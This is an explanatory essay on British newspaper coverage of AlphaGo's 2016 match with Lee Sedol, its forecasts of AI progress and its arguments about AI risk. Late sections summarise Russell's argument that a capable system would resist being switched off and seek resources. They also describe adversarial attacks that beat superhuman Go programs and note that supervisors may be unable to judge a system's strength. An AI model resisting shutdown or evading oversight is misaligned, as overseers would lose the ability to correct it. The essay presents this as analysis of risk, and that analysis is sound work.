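# How the Guardian and the Observer covered AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, March 2016

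## The match and the articles the two papers published

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, an ancient board game for two players. DeepMind, a London company led by Demis Hassabis and owned by Google since 2014, built the program. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, and won four of them. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, and the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, covered the story from late January, when DeepMind announced an earlier win over a weaker professional, until a few days after the last game. Some of their articles reported the games, while others used the result to discuss where artificial intelligence (AI) was heading.

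### Go, and why search alone could not master it

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so in Seoul White received 7.5 points in compensation, and the half-point ruled out a tie.

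Go's rules take minutes to learn, but the number of possible continuations makes the game difficult for a programmer. A player has about 35 legal moves at a typical turn in chess and about 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. The games in Seoul lasted between 176 and 280 moves. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, the post in which DeepMind presented the program, wrote that the number of possible games in Go is more than a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) times that in chess.

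In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the scientific paper on AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) attributed Go's difficulty to how hard it is to judge a position, as well as to the game's size. A chess program that stops looking ahead after a few moves can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces left on the board. In Go every stone is worth the same, and whether a group is strong or doomed may become clear only much later.

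### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind first trained a neural network, a system of millions of adjustable connections, to imitate human experts. After training on 30 million moves from their games, this "policy network" could predict the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%.

Copying experts produces a player at best about as good as the experts, so versions of the network next played thousands of games against each other. DeepMind adjusted the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with winning or losing as the only signal. According to Silver and Hassabis, the improved network could beat the best existing Go programs without looking ahead. DeepMind then used the self-play games to train another network, the "value network", which estimates who will win from any position.

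AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which played out many possible continuations and picked the move that did best across them. The policy network limited the search to plausible moves. If it left ten moves out of 250, looking four moves ahead would mean 10,000 sequences instead of 4 billion. The value network estimated the winner of a position, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

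AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. This made some of its moves look slack to professionals. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, a note written after a Cornell lecture on the program, called its ingredients fairly standard and said most would be familiar to students in a reinforcement learning class.

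When DeepMind announced AlphaGo on 27 January 2016, the program had won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs. It had also beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 behind closed doors in London the previous October. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. But Fan was ranked 2 dan and Lee 9 dan, the top professional rank, and experts had found errors in AlphaGo's play. Lee and most observers expected him to win.

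### Five games in Seoul

The match took place at the Four Seasons Hotel, for a prize of $1 million. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second countdown periods. Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones. Play started at 1 p.m. local time, which was 4 a.m. in London, so a British newspaper could publish the result online that morning but in print only the next day.

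Lee resigned the first game, on 9 March, after 186 moves, with almost half an hour left on his clock. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a running account on Google's blog, described the players as neck and neck throughout. According to the match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, AlphaGo started fighting early and played much more aggressively than it had against Fan.

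AlphaGo played the most famous move of the match, move 37, in the second game on 10 March. It placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's on the right side of the board, a "shoulder hit", where the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. Dean recounts that DeepMind's engineers looked into the algorithm and put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. AlphaGo could choose such a move because, although it had trained on human games to predict what people would play, its search could overrule that prediction. Lee resigned after 211 moves and called AlphaGo's game "near-perfect". The British Go Association describes move 37 as the apparent turning point, but that may be too simple. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, thought Lee's answer was "exquisite" and that the advantage changed hands several times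 afterwards.

On 12 March Lee tried to complicate the game with an all-or-nothing fight, but AlphaGo survived it and won in 176 moves, clinching the match. Lee apologised for having disappointed people.

Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo had the better position until Lee wedged a stone into its centre at move 78. Hassabis told BBC radio that the program had given this move a very low probability. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate fell sharply at move 87, and AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves before resigning at move 180. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that the search had discarded the one line of play that mattered. If so, AlphaGo lost this game because of the same narrowing of the search that made Go manageable for it. Journalists applauded Lee at the press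 conference, where he said of the win, "I would not trade it for anything else in the world".

For the last game, on 15 March, Lee asked to play Black, because a win with Black would be worth more. AlphaGo made an early mistake in the bottom right corner and recovered. Lee resigned after 280 moves, about two and a half points behind. The Korean channel KBS suspended its normal programmes to show the game.

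### Two papers with one website

In 2016 the Guardian and the Observer both belonged to Guardian Media Group, which the Scott Trust owns. The group had bought the Observer in 1993 and ran it as the Guardian's sister paper until Tortoise Media took it over in 2025. The Observer's articles appeared on the Guardian's website, so readers can easily credit them to the wrong paper.

Sources disagree about which paper published Jason Millar's essay on the ethics of AI. A notice on Ohio State's website, *Moral Algorithms Conference participant, Jason Millar, argues that advances in AI demands* (2016), credits the Guardian. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, in a dated list of media mentions, places the essay in the Observer's comment pages of 13 March. The list is almost certainly right, since 13 March was a Sunday and the Guardian prints no Sunday edition.

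The tables below take their dates, titles and papers from that list. Print and online titles often differed, and the same report can appear under both. The association names no authors for the Guardian and Observer pieces, so a dash means only that its list omits the author's name; the piece may still have been signed.

The run-up, from the announcement of the Fan Hui result to the eve of the match:

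| Date (2016) | Paper | Author | Title | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Guardian | – | "All systems Go in a win for artificial intelligence" (online: "Google AI in landmark victory over Go grandmaster") | News report |
| 31 January | Observer | John Naughton | "Can Google's AlphaGo really feel it in its algorithms?" | Column |
| 5 February | Guardian | – | "Google's AI AlphaGo to take on world No 1 ..." | News report |
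| 16 February | Guardian online | Clemency Burton-Hill | "The superhero of artificial intelligence: can this genius keep it in ..." | Profile of Hassabis |
| 7 March | Guardian online | – | "Google's artificial intelligence machine to battle human champion of 'Go'" | Preview |
| 8 March | Guardian | – | "It's tougher than chess. So can a computer beat humanity's best at Go?" | Preview |

From the first game to the days after the last:

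| Date (2016) | Paper | Author | Title | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Guardian online | Steven Borowiec | "Google's AlphaGo AI defeats human in first game of Go contest" | Report, game one |
| 10 March | Guardian | – | "Go figure - AI program beats champion in board game first" | Report, game one |
| 10 March | Guardian | Unsigned | "Machines can't feel, but people will certainly feel their effect" | Editorial |
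| 10 March | Guardian | – | "Pass notes No 3,642: Go" | Short humorous column |
| 10 March | Guardian online | – | "Google's AlphaGo wins second game against Go champion" | Report, game two |
| 11 March | Guardian online | – | "AlphaGo wins second game against champion" | Report, game two |
| 12 March | Guardian online | – | "AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in third consecutive Go game" | Report, game three |
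| 13 March | Observer | – | "Go champion throws in towel as computer sweeps the board" | Report, game three |
| 13 March | Observer | Jason Millar | "The momentous advance in artificial intelligence demands a new set of ethics" | Opinion |
| 14 March | Guardian | – | "Go figure: human champion demonstrates that AI program is not invincible after all" | Report, game four |
| 15 March | Guardian | – | "The computer that learns by thinking" | Follow-up |
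| 15 March | Guardian online | – | "Sour grapes at Facebook over Google's AI victory" | Follow-up |
| 15 March | Guardian online | – | "The NHS is a much bigger challenge for DeepMind than Go" | Follow-up |
| 16 March | Guardian | – | "Google AI defeats Go master to win series 4-1" | Report, game five |
| 18 March | Guardian | Tom Chatfield | "How much should we fear the rise of artificial intelligence?" | Opinion |

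Only three of the 21 entries are from the Observer, roughly what one would expect, since it is a weekly and the Guardian is a daily. Game three ended on a Saturday, so the news that AlphaGo had won the match first appeared in print in the Observer. Lee's win on the Sunday went into Monday's Guardian.

The headline of 5 February contains a small error. Ke Jie of China, not Lee, was the world's number one at the time. DeepMind described Lee as the top player "over the last decade".

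### The headlines on the match

The Guardian gave Steven Borowiec's report of the first game a starker headline than its competitors used, in which AlphaGo "defeats human". The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match Draws Global News Coverage* (2016) collected ten headlines on the day of the game, including those of the New York Times, Wired and the Telegraph. Eight of them give Lee's name or a title such as champion, master or grandmaster, and New Scientist's refers to him as "the world's best human at Go".

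In later headlines, the papers treated the match more as a sporting contest. The Observer described the champion as throwing in the towel after game three. After game four, the Guardian presented Lee's win as proof that AlphaGo could lose, though the program had already won the match.

None of the eight headlines on the games mentions a danger from AI. This is weak evidence about the reports themselves, because a headline leaves out most of an article. Still, the headlines that do hint at trouble all belong to other kinds of writing: the editorial of 10 March, Millar's essay, Chatfield's piece on how much to fear AI, and the February profile, with its question about whether Hassabis could keep AI in check.

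## What the coverage said about the speed of AI progress

The Guardian and the Observer conflated three claims about speed, from narrowest to boldest: that AlphaGo won sooner than experts had forecast, that AI as a whole was advancing faster than expected, and that AlphaGo was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and do most intellectual tasks that a human can. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a program could win at Go ten years early without AI in general speeding up, and both could happen without bringing AGI any closer.

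### Where the "decade early" claim came from

Alex Hern reported in the Guardian on 27 January 2016 that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui had come a decade early. He based this on a forecast by Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo. Coulom made the forecast in an interview for Alan Levinovitz's 2014 Wired article *The Mystery of Go*. Asked when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap, Coulom answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic.

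DeepMind also said that AlphaGo had succeeded about a decade early. In the abstract of their paper, Silver and colleagues described the win as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", without naming a forecaster. After the last game in Seoul, Hassabis wrote in his running account that the success had come "a decade earlier than many predicted". A decade slightly overstates the gap from Coulom's forecast. His ten years would have ended in 2024, so AlphaGo beat Fan eight to nine years early.

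Steven Borowiec's report for the Guardian on 12 March, when AlphaGo clinched the match, included the phrase "much faster than previously expected". By itself, the phrase doesn't specify how much faster or whose expectations it refers to, and a reader could easily apply it to all of AI.

Others besides Coulom had expected a long wait. David Levy, who had correctly forecast the year a computer would beat the world chess champion, wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* in February 2016 that he had been telling people Go would take until about 2035. "Well, I was wrong," he added. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, had guessed in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more. After the match, he admitted to the same reporter that he had been "way off", in an article carried by the Deccan Herald.

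But other people had expected the win at about the time it came. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected some of their forecasts in a late February blog post, *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016). He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go and thought the decade claim arguably rested on cherry-picked forecasts. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, had told him at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and arrived at 2015. Levinovitz's own article includes a 2007 forecast by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue. Hsu said much the same as Coulom did in 2014, but his forecast put the date at about 2017.

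| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | How AlphaGo compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | A hundred years, maybe longer | About 80 years early |
| David Levy | Repeated after 1994 | About 2035 | About 19 years early |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Maybe ten years | About 8 years early |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | About ten years | About a year early |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Five years at most | Within the limit |
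| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | About a year late |

Half of these forecasts missed by eight years or more and half were close. They aren't a fair sample either, because Brundage was looking for counterexamples. Bowling's answer came in a private conversation that became public only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan. Yamashita's trend slowed after 2011, and Brundage concedes that repeating the exercise in 2015 would probably have given a later date. Hsu was nearly right about the year but wrong about the method. He favoured the kind of search used in chess programs and doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would matter much, but AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo search.

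Some specialists gave no date. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) rated the best programs on the full board as strong amateurs and wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the grand masters. So Hern was right that AlphaGo had surprised well-informed people, but the evidence doesn't show that experts agreed the win was ten years off.

### Better ideas or bigger computers

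Anyone who forecasts from past Go programs assumes that the next one will have similar resources, but AlphaGo had far more. Brundage estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on Go. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's used 64 graphics processors.

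The extra hardware made a large difference. Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 800 points means winning about 99 games in 100. By Brundage's reading, hardware alone raised the program from around 2,200 points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. He estimated that on a single graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone. At a gathering about a year earlier, specialists in game AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

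But hardware can't be the whole explanation. When Silver and colleagues switched off the search, the network still won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best previous network, trained only to copy human moves, won 11%. Fast processors during play do little for a program that doesn't look ahead, so most of that gain must have come from training. A researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in AI technique than Deep Blue, but noted that Deep Blue had beaten the best human player and AlphaGo had not yet done so.

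Brundage also used the hardware results to forecast the match. DeepMind had tested the versions at two seconds a move. He extended the curve to about five minutes a move, closer to the conditions in Seoul, and got a rating roughly equal to Lee's. Because DeepMind was improving the program in other ways too, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of beating Lee. This crude method predicted the result better than most professionals' intuition did.

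### Lawrence's steam engine

Even a win that really did come ten years early would be weak evidence about AI as a whole. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, made a related point in the Guardian at the very start of the run-up to the match. In *Google AI versus the Go grandmaster*, he argued that computers learn much less efficiently than people do. He compared the way AlphaGo used data to the way Thomas Newcomen's steam engine used coal. The engine, first built in 1712, pumped water out of mines and burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at collieries, where coal was cheap.

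The numbers support his claim. A person who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaGo first trained on 30 million human moves, or about 150,000 games at around 200 moves each, which is slightly fewer than that person would play. It then played more than a million games against itself in a day, over five times that person's lifetime total.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. A person playing ten games a day would need about 8,200 years to play that many. They had first tried training the network on human games, but it memorised who had won each one, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on positions it had already seen. Using one position from each self-play game almost closed this gap. DeepMind could generate so many games because each extra one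 took almost no additional resources.

The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because a professional doesn't work the game out alone from 180,000 attempts, but starts with teachers and centuries of recorded play. Still, a gap this large matters for what the method could do next. In AFP's *Game over! Computer wins series against Go champion* (2016), Hassabis hoped to apply AlphaGo's techniques to health care, among other areas, but a hospital can't provide data from a million new patients a day.

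Lawrence's argument is weaker as evidence about pace. How many examples a program needs is a separate question from how soon it reaches a given level. A wasteful learner can improve every year if computing keeps getting cheaper, and Newcomen's engine drained the mines despite being wasteful. Results from many different tasks are more useful for judging the pace of AI as a whole than any argument from Go. Brundage pointed to a few that were available in February 2016, including image recognition and Atari video games, where the typical program had gone from roughly human scores to well above them within about two years.

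### Did forecasters go on expecting too little?

Brundage's forecasts for 2017, made soon after the match, are evidence against the idea that AlphaGo revealed a general habit of underestimating AI, because the four he marked as false had all predicted too much progress. According to his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), these were on speech recognition, the video games StarCraft and Montezuma's Revenge, and transfer learning (using what a system has learned in one task to do another). His overall score was only slightly better than chance. He did best where he could extend a numerical trend and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts. His Atari forecasts came true, but partly because researchers had used much more computing power, a complication that also applies to AlphaGo.

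Ten years after the match, people were mostly making the opposite error and underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

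In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field) during 2027. They first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This was slower than they expected, but their scenario assumed extremely fast progress.

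Borowiec's phrase therefore fits 2025 and 2026 better than the period just after the match, though nobody could have learned that from Go. In the Observer in January, John Naughton had reasoned from fast progress to an existential threat. His argument depended on the broad claim about AI, but AlphaGo supported only the narrow one.

### A general method and a program that played only Go

Robin McKie went furthest, writing in the Observer that AlphaGo had won with "general" and not "narrow" intelligence. But AlphaGo was a narrow AI, a system that can do only one kind of task. It could play Go but not draughts. AFP's report of 12 March used both terms more carefully, describing general intelligence as "the ultimate goal in AI", not as what had beaten Lee.

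The confusion is understandable because Hassabis kept describing AlphaGo's methods as general purpose. He meant that the training method was general, not the trained program. In DeepMind's earlier work on Atari games, researchers used one learning algorithm with the same settings for about fifty games, but they trained a separate copy for each, and a copy trained on one game had not learned the others. Brundage described this kind of progress as "general approaches for building narrow systems" and warned that it would not necessarily bring general systems much closer.

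AlphaGo's training wasn't entirely general either. It started from human games, parts of the search used hand-chosen features of Go, and two of the lead researchers, David Silver and Aja Huang, had long experience with computer Go. DeepMind did not make McKie's claim. In its post after the match, Google wrote that "we're still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks, and Hassabis thought human-level AI was decades away. In a Scientific American article, *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, Littman (2016) treated the win as "a relatively narrow achievement".

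Later results strengthened the case for the method. Schaeffer and colleagues had written in 2014 that a program able to learn any game well from its rules alone would be a big step towards a general-purpose learner, and that nobody had yet managed it. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. After three days and nearly five million games of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero followed in December and used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game, so each trained program could play only one. Lawrence's complaint about efficiency also seems to have still held, since AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games.

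The general systems of the 2020s started with language models trained on enormous amounts of text, rather than with AlphaGo. But Todd lists reinforcement learning and extra computing time for each answer among the four things driving recent progress, and AlphaGo had used both, with the extra computing time going to its search. McKie was wrong about the program that beat Lee, but its methods did prove useful for building more general programs.

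## Which dangers the commentators saw

AlphaGo worried writers in the two papers for different reasons. In the Observer, John Naughton raised an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Jason Millar, also in the Observer, feared that engineers were losing control of their systems. The Guardian's unsigned editorial was about the power AI gives its owners. The three arguments share few premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

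### From a board game to an existential threat

Naughton's column, "Can Google's AlphaGo really feel it in its algorithms?", ran on 31 January, during the run-up to the match. His argument is roughly this:

1. AI far more capable than people could threaten humanity's existence.
2. Hassabis thinks AI of that kind is a long way off.
3. DeepMind's own progress "suggests otherwise".
4. So the threat may be nearer than Hassabis thinks.

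The argument depends mostly on the third line, which rests largely on one result in one game, however early it came. To conclude from that result that AI will be dangerous, a reader has to assume that whatever had held programs back in Go was also holding them back elsewhere. This is doubtful, because Go, as Dean points out, has deterministic rules and a single win-or-lose reward at the end, and persuading people or running a company has neither.

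*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made a similar point about Deep Blue, which could not even play draughts. The paper described the safety of a system that works across many unfamiliar settings as a "qualitatively different class of problem". Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have long argued that superintelligence could be catastrophic, so they had no motive to play down the danger.

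Naughton's interest in intuition gives him a somewhat better argument. Oxford's Practical Ethics blog noted that professional Go players often explain a move by saying only that it felt right. Anyone who had thought machines would never make such judgements lost a reason to believe that human-level AI must be far off. But AlphaGo only had to mimic the results of intuition, and it could do that in Go without being able to do it anywhere else.

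Naughton was right in the sense that one surprising win was a reason to worry somewhat more, though it did not come close to showing that Hassabis was wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone in January 2016 gave a 20% chance to dangerous AI arriving much sooner than Hassabis thought, and considered an early win at Go twice as likely in that case as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the win should have raised the 20% to 33%.

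A stronger case for alarm came from how quickly AlphaGo improved between October and March. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, joked in reply that Mars had gone from its first settler to overpopulation in five months. DeepMind had fixed the match date in advance, so he thought it unlikely that the program would be about as good as Lee on the day. A narrow 3–2 result would have surprised him most, and the match ended 4–1. This is some evidence that a program may stay level with the best humans only briefly, which would leave people little time to react. It doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

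Naughton's conclusion has held up better than his argument, since a Go result in January 2016 was no sign of the language models to come. By October 2026 Hassabis no longer thought human-level AI was decades away and expected AGI within two or three years, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on his Wall Street Journal interview. That would be about 13 years after Naughton's column. Hassabis also worries about AI going rogue, according to *Hassabis on chess and AI* (ChessBase, 2026), which reported on a video from August. Genewein (2026), of DeepMind, now treats the passage from AGI to superintelligence as a subject for experiments and governance in *What comes after AGI?*.

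### Two replies to the fear of extinction

In his essay on AlphaGo, the science-fiction writer Adam Roberts disputed a different part of the argument, doubting that the program's descendants would attack us. This seems right as a reply to films about robot uprisings, since nothing in a program that maximises its chance of winning at Go resembles hatred of people.

Fiction is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous, though. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in novels and films, which explore only entertaining scenarios, with humanlike heroes and a struggle long enough for a plot. These may overlap very little with the probable scenarios. So even if a robot war is a silly idea, the risk may not be small, because a system could do great harm while pursuing an aim other than attacking people.

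Michael Cook, who researches AI and games, focused more on the source of the fear, arguing that judging AI by whether it beats people feeds a fear of replacement or extinction. The coverage gives his argument some support, because a contest needs a loser and the Guardian's headline included the words "defeats human". A program that helped Lee to play better Go would also have been an achievement, but readers would probably not have seen it as a step towards human extinction.

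Cook's point explains why readers might be afraid, but a fear with a poor origin can still be justified. Beating people is also a relevant measure for some risks. If people ever need to correct or stop a system that is working against them, it will matter a great deal whether the system can outplay them. Cook's complaint still holds for most other purposes.

### Does surprise show a loss of control?

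Millar's essay, "The momentous advance in artificial intelligence demands a new set of ethics", appeared in the Observer on 13 March, the morning after AlphaGo clinched the match. He argued that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, surprises the people who build it. He took this as evidence that they lack control over it, and so argued that governance was needed now. "Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable", an article on the academic news site The Conversation, warned that a program like AlphaGo explores strategies in ways no human would, and that people have no insight into the methods it will find.

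A machine can surprise its programmers without being out of their control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used Deep Blue to explain why. Its programmers were not world champions, so it would have lost to Kasparov if it had played only the moves they could foresee. They had to give up predicting its moves, but they kept a justified confidence that those moves would steer the game towards a win. Similarly, nobody at DeepMind could have been expected to predict move 37, but the team had good reason to think AlphaGo would win the game.

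Yudkowsky took this further in his piece on the match, suggesting that a very strong player be thought of as a time machine that always outputs a move leading to victory. An observer can't predict the move and may not recognise its strength even after seeing it. He compared this to showing the plans for an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who wouldn't know enough about heat and pressure to see why it cools a house. On this view, a working Go program should produce surprising moves, and Millar's inference fails.

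A predictable outcome is reassuring only if people want that outcome. In Go this is easy to arrange, because DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and the rules define winning exactly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They thought some guarantee of this odd kind might be the only one available for a general system. Engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, because they couldn't check its behaviour in every situation.

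Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described how a slightly wrong objective can have very bad results. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) observed that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. AlphaGo's objective left out the winning margin, which was harmless, but leaving out something people depended on would be serious.

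### When the strong player loses

A confident prediction of a win can also be wrong, as it was in the fourth game. Yudkowsky had written most of his piece after game two, when he thought that people who believed they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes were probably wrong. After game four, he added a note saying that the game had at least partly invalidated the piece. AlphaGo now seemed to him "superhuman with bugs", mixing moves too clever for humans to follow with a few that were simply bad.

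Later experiments suggest that such bugs are hard to find and even harder to remove. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available, which also learned by self-play. They trained an opposing program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the opposing program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

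The attacking program was bad at Go and lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo failed to detect the threat, and it still lost 72% of the games even when it searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

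| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from the attack | The original attack never won, but a retrained version won 92% of games |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | A new variant of the attack won 90% of games |
| A different type of neural network | The same kind of attack still worked |

Programs far stronger than any human kept falling into the trap, although a person can teach a novice to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause, because a program trained only against its own style of play may never have its weaknesses exposed. AlphaGo's training also depended on self-play, but these experiments did not test AlphaGo.

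So Millar's worry was reasonable, but his argument for it was poor. Surprising failures show a lack of control, at least when the makers can't predict where the next one will be, but surprising good moves don't. The match also suggested a problem for human supervisors. Professionals following the early games thought they were close, while Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been falling throughout. AlphaGo was not hiding its strength, since it probably had no model of human beings. Yudkowsky later conceded that the games might have looked close only because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search. Still, if experts who could see the whole board couldn't tell who was winning, supervisors of a less transparent system could hardly expect to do better.

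Millar treated a lack of understanding as the reason for governance to come "now", but Hassabis has since drawn the opposite conclusion. In the October 2026 interview, as 程 reports it, he said that regulating something people don't yet fully understand almost guarantees the wrong rules, which do more harm than having none. Which of them is right depends on how much harm a failure would do in the meantime. Losing a game of Go does very little harm, so the match couldn't show that governance was urgent, and evidence for that has to come from systems that make decisions about people.

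### A program that could not explain its moves

Naughton also pointed out that AlphaGo could not explain its moves. That alone doesn't distinguish the program from a professional who says a move felt right. People accept that answer from a professional because the result of the game tests the player's judgement, and the same test applied to AlphaGo.

Most decisions don't produce a score that shows whether they were right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a bank that uses a machine-learning program to judge mortgage applications. The bank has hidden each applicant's race from the program, but approvals of black applicants keep falling. When investigators submit ten equally qualified test applications, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program relies on a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. With a simpler, more transparent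 method, an auditor might discover that the program was using addresses in poor areas. Naughton's complaint is strong in this case, because a high average score would not put right the wrong done to the rejected applicants.

The inability to explain isn't absolute, though. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Hassabis and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and presented them to four leading grandmasters as example positions. All four got better at solving such positions. Extracting knowledge this way is slower and less complete than having a program give its reasons, but it shows that people can learn some of what looks like inhuman intuition.

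### Power in human hands

The Guardian published its editorial online on 9 March, after the first of the five games, and printed it the next day under the headline "Machines can't feel, but people will certainly feel their effect". The writer treated fear of death as the test of sentience, which a Go program plainly fails, and therefore saw AI as a tool whose danger lay in its effects on people. AI's growing power "should frighten us all", the writer argued, because it could widen inequality, extend surveillance and leave workers with jobs that need less skill.

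The argument hardly needed the match, and one game was weak evidence for such broad claims. It would have been just as strong if Lee had won all five games, because it depends on AI being useful to companies and governments, and a program can watch people or simplify their jobs without playing superhuman Go. The Conversation's *Computer's Go victory reminds us that we need to question our reliance* reached a similar view by looking at business. It argued that AI on the internet existed mainly to make people click, and that the present risk came from building such systems into the centre of society, not from killer robots.

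AlphaGo's history gives mixed evidence on whether that power stays concentrated. DeepMind had far more staff and hardware than its rivals, and Yudkowsky stressed that one company with a big insight had leapt ahead without needing to trade with the firms that sold Go programs. But DeepMind also published its method. Wang and colleagues recount that by 2019 KataGo had beaten other strong open programs after training that would have taken one graphics processor 513 days. One of those programs had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, so within about three years of the match anyone could download a superhuman Go player. Systems that cost far more to train may not spread so easily, and free Go programs do little to help workers whose employers buy better surveillance systems.

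### Competence without consciousness

The editorial is less convincing when it moves from saying that AI cannot feel to saying that AI is a tool, so the danger comes from its uses. Bostrom accepts that people can misuse AI, as they can other technologies, but he also worries about a system that pursues goals of its own and is very good at achieving them. Russell said in 2014 that the main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well the chosen actions serve the objective that the designer has specified, so better decisions make things worse if that objective doesn't match what people value.

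Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Someone who applied the editorial's test and waited for signs of fear would miss this danger. A machine that didn't fear death could still resist people who tried to switch it off, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

Fear of death is a doubtful test of sentience too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky define sentience as the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain, and a mouse can presumably feel pain without having any idea of death. For them, sentience bears on how people ought to treat a machine. If it can suffer, hurting it needs a justification, as hurting a mouse does. They agreed with the editorial that people owed no such consideration to the AI systems of the time. But how people ought to treat a machine is a separate question from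 whether it might harm them.

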